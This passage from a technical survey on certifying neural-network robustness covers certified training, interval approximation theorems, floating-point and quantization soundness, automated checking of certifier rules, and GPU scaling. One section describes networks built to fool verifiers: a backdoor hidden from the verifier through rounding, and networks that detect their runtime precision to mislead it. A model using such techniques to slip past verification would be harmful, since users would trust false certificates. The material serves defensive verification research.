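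The hBox row shows that the problem is in the optimization. hBox is strictly tighter than boxes, so it certifies every image that boxes certify on the same network. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% of images on the convolutional MNIST network trained with boxes. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so the optimizer did not find weights as good as ones that exist.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. CROWN's bound can jump when a lower slope switches between 0 and 1. On the small network, raising the biases of x3 and x4 from −0.01 to 0.01 lowers the margin's bound from 1 to −0.98. On that side of the jump, the bound rises by 2 for every unit of bias, so the optimizer increases the bias and moves further from the better value. hBox's bound also jumps when a neuron becomes active and an exact equation replaces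 its interval. The bounds from boxes and DeepZ change continuously with the weights.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Suppose the first layer's weights move by a step δ along the gradient. With boxes, the output bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by slopes u/(u − l), which puts δ into denominators, and later layers combine these fractions into ratios of polynomials of higher degree. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a maximum degree of 60,000, or 20,100 if the hidden-layer bounds are computed with boxes. These are worst cases, and the high-degree terms may be tiny in practice, but a function of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

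Only boxes are both continuous and insensitive, which fits the table, but with only five relaxations, any other advantage unique to boxes would fit it equally well. To test continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount ω at each end. In a second version, which is always tighter, the widening varied between 0 and ω, with jumps as the bounds changed. At ω = 1, networks trained with the fixed widening were certified on 80.0% of the MNIST images. Those trained with the varying widening were certified on 81.8% when it had few jumps. When it had the most jumps, they were certified on only 57.0% on average over four runs, with large differences between runs. The harm from many jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, although at ω = 0.01 the jumps did no visible harm.

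The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. DeepZ is continuous but still trains badly. However, attempts to repair one property of a relaxation often damaged another, and none of the modified relaxations did better than boxes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* accepts the same explanation but tries to smooth the loss instead of replacing the relaxation. According to Mao and colleagues, boxes are still the most effective relaxation for training.

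### The accuracy given up

Earlier comparisons often took a rival method's results from its original paper, which used a different certifier and training schedule. Mao and colleagues retrained networks with six certified training methods, using the same architecture and certifier for all six, and tuned each method. The table shows the method that certified the most images in each setting. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

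| Dataset and epsilon | Accuracy, ordinary training | Best certified method | Its accuracy | Certified | Certified with IBP | Best accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.26% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 93.80% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 55.99% | 72.42% |
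| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.28% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 19.82% | 33.16% |

Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by 37 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Few users would accept a classifier that is wrong on almost half of unaltered images in return for a guarantee on a third of the images. At the same CIFAR-10 setting, the adversarially trained network that performs best under attack classifies 78.95% of unaltered images correctly, but its robustness is unproven.

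A better certifier would barely raise the certified accuracy of networks trained for certification, because the networks' own accuracy and robustness limit it. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network resists attacks on 36.02% of the images, and the certifier proves robustness on 35.41%. The largest such gap for the networks in the table is 3.3 points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Newer methods help most at small epsilons, where smaller boxes interfere less with learning. Their advantage over well-tuned IBP nearly disappears at large epsilons, and is only 15 images out of 10,000 on MNIST at epsilon 0.3. CROWN-IBP does better than IBP on TinyImageNet, with 22.14%, but worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 32.59%. The paradox therefore applies to training with tight bounds alone, and combining them with boxes sometimes helps.

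The six methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, 452 images were not certified for any of the six networks. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images, so some images seem to be hard for all these methods.

### A suitable network always exists

The losses on CIFAR-10 could mean that networks simple enough for boxes cannot represent a good classifier. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that this is not so. Let f be a continuous real-valued function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network with the following property for every box B in that set. If the true range of f on B is [l, u], box analysis of the network returns an interval that

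- lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], and
- contains [l + δ, u − δ].

If B is a single point, box analysis simply runs the network, so the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere.

The proof builds the network in four steps:

1. Divide the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. The value of f at a point is its minimum plus the part of each slice that lies below the graph there.
2. Choose a grid of inputs so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
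3. For each slice, find the grid rectangles on which f lies above it, as needed to cover every box where f exceeds the slice by at least δ/2. Build a small network for each rectangle, called a bump, that outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
4. Add the bumps of each slice and cut the sum s off at 1 by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − s).

If f is well above a slice throughout B, some bump is exactly 1 throughout B. The other bumps cannot be negative, so the cut-off returns exactly 1. If f is well below the slice throughout B, every bump is exactly 0. Box analysis can therefore lose precision only at slices near the two ends of f's true range on B. At most two slices at each end contribute an error, each of at most δ/2.

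Suppose the adversarially trained network is truly robust on all of the 42.48% of CIFAR-10 images where it resisted attacks. The theorem then implies that some other network has almost the same outputs, and that boxes could certify that network on all of these images whose margins are not too close to zero.

The theorem does not give a practical way to find that network. The construction requires the values of f throughout the input space, but a training program has only labelled examples. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the number of bumps can grow with it. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network must be and whether ordinary training could find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions and shows that constructing such a network is computationally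 hard in general.

### Why exact bounds are a different matter

The approximation theorem permits an error of δ. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask when the error can be zero for continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. They call an analysis precise if it returns the function's exact minimum and maximum on every box in the domain, and they allow any finite ReLU network that computes the function.

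For functions of one input, precision depends on the relaxation. Boxes can be precise for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|, whichever network computes it. DeepPoly's linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can also be precise for every convex function, including |x|. Joint constraints on several neurons can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one input.

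No finite ReLU network that computes the two-input function max(x1, x2) has exact bounds on every box, even under the triangle relaxation. This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find by hand. The function never decreases when an input increases, so its minimum and maximum lie at opposite corners of the box.

The usual network for the maximum of two inputs computes x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, although the true maximum is 1. By the approximation theorem, some much larger network approximates the same function and has even its box bounds within 0.01 of the true minimum and maximum on every input box. This is compatible with the other theorem, which allows no error, because the approximation theorem allows an arbitrarily small one. A small error affects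 certification only when the true margin is even smaller.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that seems closer to contradicting the approximation theorem. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that boxes cannot prove. This specification is chosen after the network is fixed, whereas the approximation theorem lets one fix the specification first, choose δ small enough for it, and then build the network. They also prove that, for any radius below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from one another that no network with one hidden layer can classify with box proofs at that radius. The approximation theorem avoids this second limit by using deeper networks.

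### Relaxations of whole layers

Constraints that relate several neurons can bound max(x1, x2) exactly. Since x1 ≤ 1, the ReLU output is at most 1 − x2, and adding x2 gives the exact maximum, 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the strongest such relaxation, which encloses the inputs and outputs of an entire layer in their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. This relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer, because a linear function has the same extremes on a set as on its convex hull.

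With a second hidden layer, it can fail. In their example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1] and the first hidden layer computes

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one is 0, and the other can be as large as 2. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for all values that occur. But (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so the convex hull contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of 0 instead of 1.

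Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error too, so no limit on the error holds for all networks. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem, even if a single hull can cover any fixed share of the layers below 100%. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting layers that copy their input until the two critical parts are too far apart for one hull to cover both. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a proof checker.

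This result is also consistent with the approximation theorem, because the relaxation can fail for one network even if another can be chosen for which it succeeds. Mao and colleagues also show that such a choice is possible in a different setting. For any network and any one input region, there is a network with the same outputs on that region for which the whole-layer relaxation is exact.

| Theorem | What is fixed first | What is then chosen | Regions covered | Error |
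|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation with boxes | Continuous function, δ > 0 | A favourable network | Every box | At most δ |
| Limit of the triangle | The function max(x1, x2) | Any network that computes it | Every box | Never zero on all of them |
| Limit of whole-layer relaxations | Relaxation, input region | An unfavourable network | The given region | As large as desired |
| Rewriting for whole-layer relaxations | Network, input region | A network with the same outputs there | The given region | Zero |

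The rewriting adds ReLUs that cut the output off at its exact minimum and maximum. Mao and colleagues present this as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, but the impossibility theorem they rely on requires exact bounds on every box. For one region, the same rewriting gives exact bounds even with boxes. In the small network, replacing x7 with 2 − max(0, 2 − x7) changes nothing for inputs in [−1, 1], where x7 never exceeds 2, but it shrinks the output's box bounds from [0, 4] to the exact [0, 2]. If the inputs range only over [−0.5, 0.5], the cut-off has no effect, and boxes return [0, 2] although the true range is [0, 1]. The network for max(x1, x2) is a better example of what joint constraints add, because the whole-layer relaxation is exact for it on every box.

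The cut-off used in rewriting a network requires the exact bounds that the certifier was supposed to find, so rewriting does not make certification easier. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but they leave the experiment to future work. Such training would have to overcome the optimization problems that already make CROWN and DeepZ worse than boxes for training.

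## Checking that the certificate is true of the program that runs

A soundness proof applies to arithmetic on real numbers, one particular set of weights, and the certifier's rules as the paper states them. The program that classifies images rounds its results and often uses compressed weights, and the certifier's rules may contain an unnoticed mistake. Any of these can make a certificate false.

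### Rounding in the certifier

A computer stores about 7 decimal digits of a number in single precision and about 16 in double precision, and it rounds the result of each operation. Rounding can push a bound past the value it is supposed to bound. Suppose a certifier works with three decimal digits, and a ReLU has input bounds −1 and 0.5. The upper line of the triangle relaxation is y ≤ (x + 1)/3. With both coefficients rounded to the nearest three-digit number, it becomes

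y ≤ 0.333·x + 0.333.

At x = 0.5 this line gives an upper bound of 0.4995, but the ReLU outputs 0.5. The line is no longer a sound bound, although the formula behind it is correct. With 16 digits the error is much smaller but still makes the bound unsound.

To prevent this, Singh and colleagues store every coefficient in DeepPoly as an interval. Each operation on intervals rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact coefficient always lies between them. In the example, the slope and the intercept both become [0.333, 0.334]. At x = 0.5 the upper ends give 0.501, which is slightly loose but sound. The lower line needs no rounding because its slope is 0 or 1, which a computer stores exactly.

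Back-substitution has to change too, because it chooses between a neuron's two linear bounds by the sign of the coefficient, and an interval may contain both signs. For a lower bound, DeepPoly treats a coefficient [w−, w+] of a neuron x_j as follows:

- If w− ≥ 0, it replaces x_j with its linear lower bound.
- If w+ ≤ 0, it replaces x_j with its linear upper bound.
- Otherwise, it replaces the whole term with a number, the lowest value of [w−, w+] times [l_j, u_j], rounded down.

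For example, a coefficient of [−0.001, 0.002] on a neuron between 0 and 3 contributes −0.003 to the lower bound. Such coefficients can arise when two terms nearly cancel. The last rule discards the neuron's relation to earlier neurons, but this usually loosens the bound only slightly because the coefficient is close to zero.

Sigmoid and tanh cause more trouble because their bounds can use the slope of a chord, (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l). When l and u are close together, both differences lose most of their accurate digits, and the computed line can cross the curve before the end of the interval. Singh and colleagues found that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses the box [f(l), f(u)], with its ends rounded outwards.

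Not every certifier takes these precautions. Singh and colleagues describe both Reluplex and Fast-Lin as unsound in floating-point arithmetic, and add that adapting Fast-Lin would not be trivial. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab claims in the documentation of its ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN) that the library is sound in floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed integer programming solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly. RefinePoly includes PRIMA's joint constraints. The extra proofs from these methods therefore come with a weaker guarantee than the proofs from the simpler DeepZ and DeepPoly.

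### Rounding in the network

Even a certifier that makes no rounding errors can be wrong about a network that does. Take a network with one input x in [0.5, 1], one hidden neuron and one margin:

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

margin = h − 16,777,216.

In real arithmetic the margin equals x, so it is at least 0.5. But in single precision, the numbers just above 16,777,216 (2^24) are 2 apart. The program rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216 for every x in the region, so it computes a margin of 0.

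DeepPoly's interval coefficients do not prevent this. Back-substitution replaces h with x + 16,777,216, and the two large constants cancel exactly, giving a lower bound of 0.5. That bound is correct for the network in exact arithmetic but false for the program. The program would get the right answer if it subtracted the constants from each other before adding x, so the order of operations matters as well as the precision. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the hardware and the software library, and it sometimes varies between runs.

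Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors affect trained networks too. They found images that a complete verifier had certified as safe but that the running network misclassified. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returned wrong results.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered an attacker who designs the network. They added a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes the classification when a certain pattern appears in the input. They used numbers of very different sizes so that rounding in the verifier's solver erased the backdoor's contribution, and the verifier certified the network as robust. Adding a tiny random change to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be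 possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound one bounds the output that the deployed program computes. The paper proves that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. It also tests existing verifiers on networks that detect features of the environment they run in, such as the precision or the order of additions, and change their behavior accordingly. Such networks could mislead every verifier tested. The hidden neuron above could serve as a detector of this kind, because subtracting the constant from it gives 0 in single precision and x in double precision.

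These attacks matter most when a network comes from someone who might want to deceive its user. A single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10^−8, so in an ordinary trained network rounding is unlikely to overturn a margin of 0.1, though it can overturn one of 10^−7. Certifiers that search for the largest provable epsilon are the most exposed to this error, because their search ends with a bound close to zero.

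A certifier can also allow for the network's rounding. In single precision, the error of a sum of n terms is at most about (n − 1)·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For x + 16,777,216 this is about 1. If the certifier widens the bounds on h by that amount, the margin's lower bound falls to about −0.5 and the certifier no longer produces the false proof. The allowance grows with the size of the layer and of its weights, so the certifier also loses some true proofs. The user must still know the precision of the deployed program, and the program must compute plain sums of products, which some convolution libraries replace with other formulas to save time.

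### Quantized networks

Phones and other small devices often run a quantized version of a network, which stores weights and activations as integers of 8 bits or fewer. Quantization changes the network far more than floating-point rounding does, and a certificate for the original network does not apply to the quantized version.

One way to recover the guarantee is to bound how much quantization changes the network's outputs over the input region. The small network has a margin of at least 1. If quantization changes each of its two outputs by less than 0.5, the margin changes by less than 1 and stays positive, so the quantized network makes the same prediction.

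Subtracting separate output bounds gives a loose bound on the difference, for the same reason as with margins. Suppose quantization replaces the weight 0.7 with 0.75, and the input x lies in [−1, 1]. The neuron ranges over [−0.7, 0.7] in the original network and [−0.75, 0.75] in the quantized one, so subtracting the intervals allows a difference of up to 1.45. But both networks receive the same x, so the real difference is 0.05·x, which is at most 0.05 in absolute value.

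*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2023) therefore follows the difference through the network layer by layer. Let y be a neuron with outgoing weight w, and let y' and w' be their quantized versions. The difference that this connection passes on is

w'·y' − w·y = w'·(y' − y) + (w' − w)·y.

The first term requires the difference from the previous layer. The second requires bounds on the neuron itself, which DeepPoly provides, and tighter bounds on y give a tighter bound on the difference. If DeepPoly's bounds show that a ReLU neuron is inactive in both networks, the difference becomes zero. Otherwise, the ReLU shrinks the difference or leaves it unchanged. Rounding an activation to the nearest stored value adds an error of up to half a step.

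If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly as a mixed integer linear program. This makes the method complete, but a standard solver for such programs rounds its own calculations, as ERAN's solver does.

Quantized networks have one advantage for certification. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order in which the program adds terms doesn't affect the sum.

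### Specifying a certifier in ConstraintFlow

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certifier is only as reliable as its abstract transformers. Each new domain or activation function needs new rules, and researchers have usually proved these sound by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* replaces the manual proofs with ProveSound, which checks rules written in a small language called ConstraintFlow. A specification in this language has three parts:

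1. The shape that the certifier stores for each neuron, with the constraints that the shape imposes on the neuron's value. For DeepPoly, these are two numbers and two linear expressions, with four inequalities.
2. A transformer for each kind of operation, which computes the new shape of a neuron from the shapes of the neurons that feed it.
3. The order in which the certifier visits the neurons.

The paper specifies a simple version of DeepPoly in 20 lines. This version covers affine steps and ReLUs, and it always uses a lower slope of 0 for an unstable ReLU. The specification relies mainly on two constructs, map and traverse. Map applies a function to every neuron in a linear expression and adds up the results, which is one round of substitution. Traverse repeats this until a stopping condition holds, so it can express the whole of back-substitution. The user can stop the substitution early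 by changing only the stopping condition.

### How ProveSound checks a transformer

A transformer has to be sound for every abstract element and every network. ProveSound turns this into a question for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For DeepPoly's upper line at an unstable ReLU, the question is whether any numbers satisfy

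l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u, y = max(0, x) and y > u(x − l)/(u − l).

A solution would be a ReLU output above the line meant to bound it. None exists, so this part of the rule is sound for all values of l, u and x. If the rule were missing the −l in the numerator, the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the faulty upper bound is only 0.5.

The harder problem is that the network is unknown. ProveSound handles this by building what the paper calls a symbolic DNN, which contains only the neurons that the transformer uses. A graph with a possible edge between any two neurons would be too large for the solver, since a network of 10,000 neurons would have about 100 million edges. For a ReLU, the symbolic DNN starts with two neurons, the input and the output, whose values and bounds are all variables. ProveSound assumes that both neurons satisfy the constraints stored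 for them before the transformer runs, and that the output is the ReLU of the input. The solver then checks that the output must also satisfy the new constraints that the transformer computes.

Some rules refer to more neurons. The paper gives a variant of DeepPoly that, for an active ReLU, substitutes once into the input's linear bounds and stores the result as the bounds of the output. To check it, ProveSound expands the input's upper bound into an expression such as

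c0 + c1·n1 + c2·n2,

where the coefficients are unknown and n1 and n2 are new neurons with constraints of their own. It makes no assumption about where these neurons are in the network, so the result doesn't depend on the architecture.

Back-substitution is a loop whose number of rounds depends on the network, so ProveSound checks it by induction. The person writing the specification supplies an invariant, a statement that should remain true throughout the loop. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one round preserves it. DeepPoly's proof on paper uses the same induction, but here the solver does the algebra. If the invariant is false or too weak, ProveSound may reject a sound transformer.

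The paper proves that a transformer that passes the check is sound for every network within limits the user sets in advance. These limits cap the number of neurons in the previous layer that feed a neuron and the number of symbolic variables, such as noise symbols, in the certifier. The number of layers is unlimited, and the paper reports checking certifiers for networks with millions of parameters per layer. It also reports that ProveSound can prove soundness and find errors for both existing and new transformers.

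According to *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), ConstraintFlow cannot directly verify transformers for the sigmoid, ELU or GELU activations because it relies on the solver Z3. Sigmoid and ELU contain exponentials, and GELU contains the Gaussian error function. The automatic check is therefore missing for some activations whose curves make manual proofs error-prone.

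### Transformers written by a language model

Once a program can check transformers automatically, an unreliable source can propose them. Gu and colleagues use a language model to generate several candidates. The prompt describes the operation, the abstract domain and the grammar of ConstraintFlow, and includes two worked examples. A conventional program checks the candidates' syntax and types, and a second model tries to repair any errors the program finds. ProveSound then accepts or rejects each candidate.

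Gu and colleagues' main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. They know of no earlier DeepPoly transformer for it that is sound for all inputs. One faulty candidate used the chord between the two ends of the curve as both the lower and the upper line. On [−4, 4] this chord is x/8 + 0.5. At x = 3 it gives 0.875, but the function is 1, so the upper line is too low.

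A bare rejection gives the model little information about how to improve. The system therefore computes a penalty from the counterexamples, based on how far the true outputs lie outside the proposed bounds, with more weight on points where the function is steep. The next prompt contains the candidate with the lowest penalty so far, along with its counterexamples. A new candidate replaces that one only if its penalty is lower by more than 0.0001.

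Gu and colleagues prove that this process reaches a sound transformer after finitely many successful steps. The faulty HardSigmoid rule had a cost of 0.023, so at most 230 successful steps could follow. But the theorem assumes that the model keeps finding improvements, which is the difficult part. In practice, the system stops after a fixed number of attempts.

Gu and colleagues tested four models and report the best of several runs for each task. For HardSigmoid, GPT-5 produced a sound transformer without any counterexamples, and GPT-4o needed a few rounds. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more repairs and counterexamples. When Gu and colleagues removed the cost function from the system with Llama 4 Maverick, most of its transformers were well-formed but unsound. When they also removed the repair step, many had syntax errors.

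They also measured how many images the GPT-5 transformers could certify. For ReLU and HardTanh, the results with DeepPoly were identical to those of the handwritten rules on every network, because the rules were mathematically the same. The next table shows results for normally trained MNIST networks with the architecture 3 × 100, at an epsilon of 0.005, a little more than one brightness step:

| Activation | Certified with the GPT-5 transformer | Certified with a handwritten one |
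|---|---|---|
| GELU | 94.0% | none available |
| ReLU6 | 73.0% | none available |
| HardTanh | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| HardSigmoid | 23.2% | none available |
| HardSwish | 19.0% | none available |
| ELU | 14.0% | none available |

Gu and colleagues describe the precision of their transformers as consistently high, but the last rows of the table do not support this. The low figures could come from loose rules or from fragile networks, and without handwritten rules or attacks for comparison, we can't tell which.

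The sigmoid transformer is loose. When the input interval has 0 in its interior, its lower line is y = 0 and its upper line is y = 1. On [−2, 2] these lines are 1 apart, while those of the handwritten DeepPoly rule are 0.34 apart. The cost function measures only unsoundness, so it does not favor tighter candidates among those that are sound.

The GELU transformer has a more serious problem. Z3 could not check it, so Gu and colleagues did so by hand. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and rises on either side, but they describe it as monotonic and take its values at the two ends of the input interval as the concrete bounds. For an input in [−2, 1], this gives a lower bound of about −0.05, when the true minimum is about −0.17. A later ReLU with input y + 0.1, where y is the GELU output, would then count as active, even though its input can be −0.07. If the program in the tests used these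 bounds, the 94% for GELU may include false certificates. This transformer was one of the few that the automatic checker did not cover, so the mistake is an argument for extending the checker to such functions.

### What the proof of a transformer leaves out

ProveSound's proofs use real arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding. When a specification calls an external solver, for example to minimize an expression under constraints, the proof assumes that the solver's answer is correct. ERAN's floating-point guarantee also excludes the external solver.

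The proof also covers only the specification, not the code that runs. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, the large libraries auto_LiRPA, ELINA and ERAN are impractical to verify directly because they use pointer arithmetic and other low-level code. A compiler can instead generate the code from a ConstraintFlow specification, but a compiler error could still make the certifier unsound even if the specification is sound.

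The certifier's settings can also be wrong. Many networks expect images normalized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and ERAN's user has to supply both numbers. If either is wrong, the certifier analyses a different function from the one the deployed program computes. ERAN first checks that the network classifies the original image correctly, which catches large mistakes of this kind but may miss small ones.

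The user can test the whole chain from the specification to the deployed program by running the program on many inputs from the region and comparing every neuron's value with its computed bounds. Passing this test does not prove that the bounds are correct, but a single value clearly outside its bounds reveals an error. For a GELU neuron with the input interval [−2, 1], any sample that brings the neuron's input near −0.75 would reveal the faulty lower bound.

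## Running the analysis on large networks and other architectures

On a large network, a certifier can run out of time or memory before completing a proof, even when its bounds would be tight enough. The time DeepPoly takes to bound one neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of their width, and it repeats this work for every neuron. GPUPoly, auto_LiRPA, Neuton and Scepter can all run DeepPoly's rules and differ mainly in how they organize the computation.

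### Where the time and memory go

During back-substitution, the certifier keeps a table of coefficients with a row for each neuron being bounded and a column for each neuron in the layer that the substitution has reached. For two neighbouring convolutional layers with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions (65,536 neurons each), a full table has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB in single precision. The certifier needs one table for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds.

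Almost all of these entries are zero because, with 3 × 3 filters, each neuron depends on only 9 positions in each of the 64 channels. All positions share the same weights, so at first the program needs to store only 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 numbers. Substituting through a ReLU layer ends this sharing, as in the small example in Singh and colleagues' paper on Scepter. The program then needs separate coefficients for each of the 1,024 positions, 38 million in total, or about 150 MB.

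Each further 3 × 3 convolution makes the window two pixels wider and taller. After the next one, the window covers 25 positions and the table takes about 420 MB. After 16 convolutions, the window would be 33 pixels wide, wider than the layer, so for neurons near the middle there are no zeros left to skip. This is one reason stopping back-substitution after a few layers can save so much time.

auto_LiRPA uses this sparsity by storing the coefficients of a convolution as small patches. GPUPoly, a 2021 implementation of DeepPoly for graphics processors, uses it by storing coefficients only for the earlier neurons that can influence the one it is bounding.

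A certifier can also skip back-substitution for many neurons. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly available in both libraries, first computes interval bounds. If a ReLU is stable under these bounds, BoxPoly keeps them, and it uses back-substitution only for the other neurons. This usually loses no precision, because the linear bounds of a stable ReLU are y = x or y = 0 whatever the exact values of l and u.

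The next table gives running times per image with Scepter on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The last column shows times for the faster variant of CROWN, which computes all hidden-layer bounds using boxes.

| Network | Training | Epsilon | DeepPoly | BoxPoly | CROWN with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 8.0 s | 0.15 s | 0.09 s |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 0.00004 | 8.4 s | 5.0 s | 0.09 s |
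| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 45 s | 0.30 s | 0.13 s |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 0.00004 | 190 s | 99 s | 0.16 s |
| VGG-16 | not given | 0.000075 | 909 s | 509 s | 2.4 s |

On the two networks trained with DiffAI, BoxPoly was 55 and 153 times faster than DeepPoly. On the two trained on attacked images, it was less than twice as fast, although epsilon was 25 times smaller. Box bounds are probably enough to prove that most ReLUs in the DiffAI networks are stable, so little back-substitution remains. Training for certification therefore makes the analysis faster as well as more likely to succeed.

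### From rules for one neuron to programs for whole layers

Researchers usually write a certifier's rules for a single neuron, but a graphics processor is fast only when it handles a whole layer at once, and it is easy to make mistakes when converting the rules. Suppose a program has to multiply the entries of a 2 × 2 table of ones by the list (2, 3). If the numbers in the list are ReLU slopes, each multiplies a column, and the result has the rows (2, 3) and (2, 3). If they are factors for whole bounds, each multiplies a row, and the result has the rows (2, 2) and (3, 3). Common numerical libraries apply a fixed rule regardless of what the numbers represent, so a program can compute the wrong result without an error message.

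Neuton, the system presented in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, automates this translation for certifiers written in ConstraintFlow. For each quantity, it records its shape for one neuron and how many times the program must repeat it to cover a layer. It uses this information to determine where to add dimensions, copy values or sum them. The paper proves that the resulting program has the same meaning as the specification.

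Neuton also has its own format for sparse tables, which divides a table into blocks that match the network's layers and stores each block compactly. Entries outside the blocks can have a default value other than zero, such as minus infinity for a lower bound not yet computed. Without this format and Neuton's rules for simplifying common sequences of operations, the programs were 30 times slower on average, and many analyses crashed or ran out of time.

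Because a new certifier needs only a new specification, researchers can test designs quickly. One such design, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 test networks and was at least as fast on half of them. Later measurements with Scepter suggest that part of SkipPoly's speed came from the implementation. With Neuton, SkipPoly took 6.4 milliseconds per image and DeepPoly took 9.5 on an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons. With Scepter, the times on that network were 1.2 milliseconds for SkipPoly and 0.7 for DeepPoly.

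### Preparing the analysis for one architecture

Neuton's programs work for any network, so they must determine during the analysis which blocks to multiply and how to store the result. The main processor computes this while the graphics processor is idle, and repeats the computation for every new image even though most of the answers never change.

Scepter makes the decisions in advance. In the small example with two convolutions of width three, the final expression for each output has five terms. This number depends only on the architecture, while the five coefficients also depend on the weights and the input region. Scepter goes through the whole analysis once using only facts about the architecture. At each step it determines the size and layout of the next table and records the arithmetic that will fill it. The user can then run the resulting program with different weights, images and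 values of epsilon, as long as the architecture stays the same.

This requires a small change to back-substitution. The general program uses non-zero coefficients to select which neurons to replace next, but Scepter doesn't have the coefficients yet. It therefore replaces every neuron that the network's connections could bring into the expression. If a coefficient turns out to be zero, the replacement adds zero to the bound. The choice between a neuron's lower and upper linear bound still depends on the sign of its coefficient, so it remains part of the arithmetic.

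Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the specialized program returns the same bounds as the general one. But specialization can change how the program rounds, so the theorem alone does not protect against rounding errors.

For DeepPoly, specialization alone made Neuton's programs about 11 times faster on ten test networks, and a standard compiler for tensor programs made them another 1.8 times faster. The same compiler made Neuton's general programs at least 2.2 times slower, because the structural decisions broke each program into hundreds of small pieces.

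### What the largest runs prove

The Scepter tests used 44 networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. These are DeepPoly's running times per image on the graphics processor:

| Network | Neurons | Scepter | auto_LiRPA | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.7 ms | 4.7 ms | 2.3 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 16 ms | 56 ms | 90 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 311,796 | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.8 s |
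| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,080 | 8.0 s | 14.8 s | 97 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,680 | 45 s | not completed | 492 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 190 s | not completed | not completed |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 909 s | not completed | not completed |

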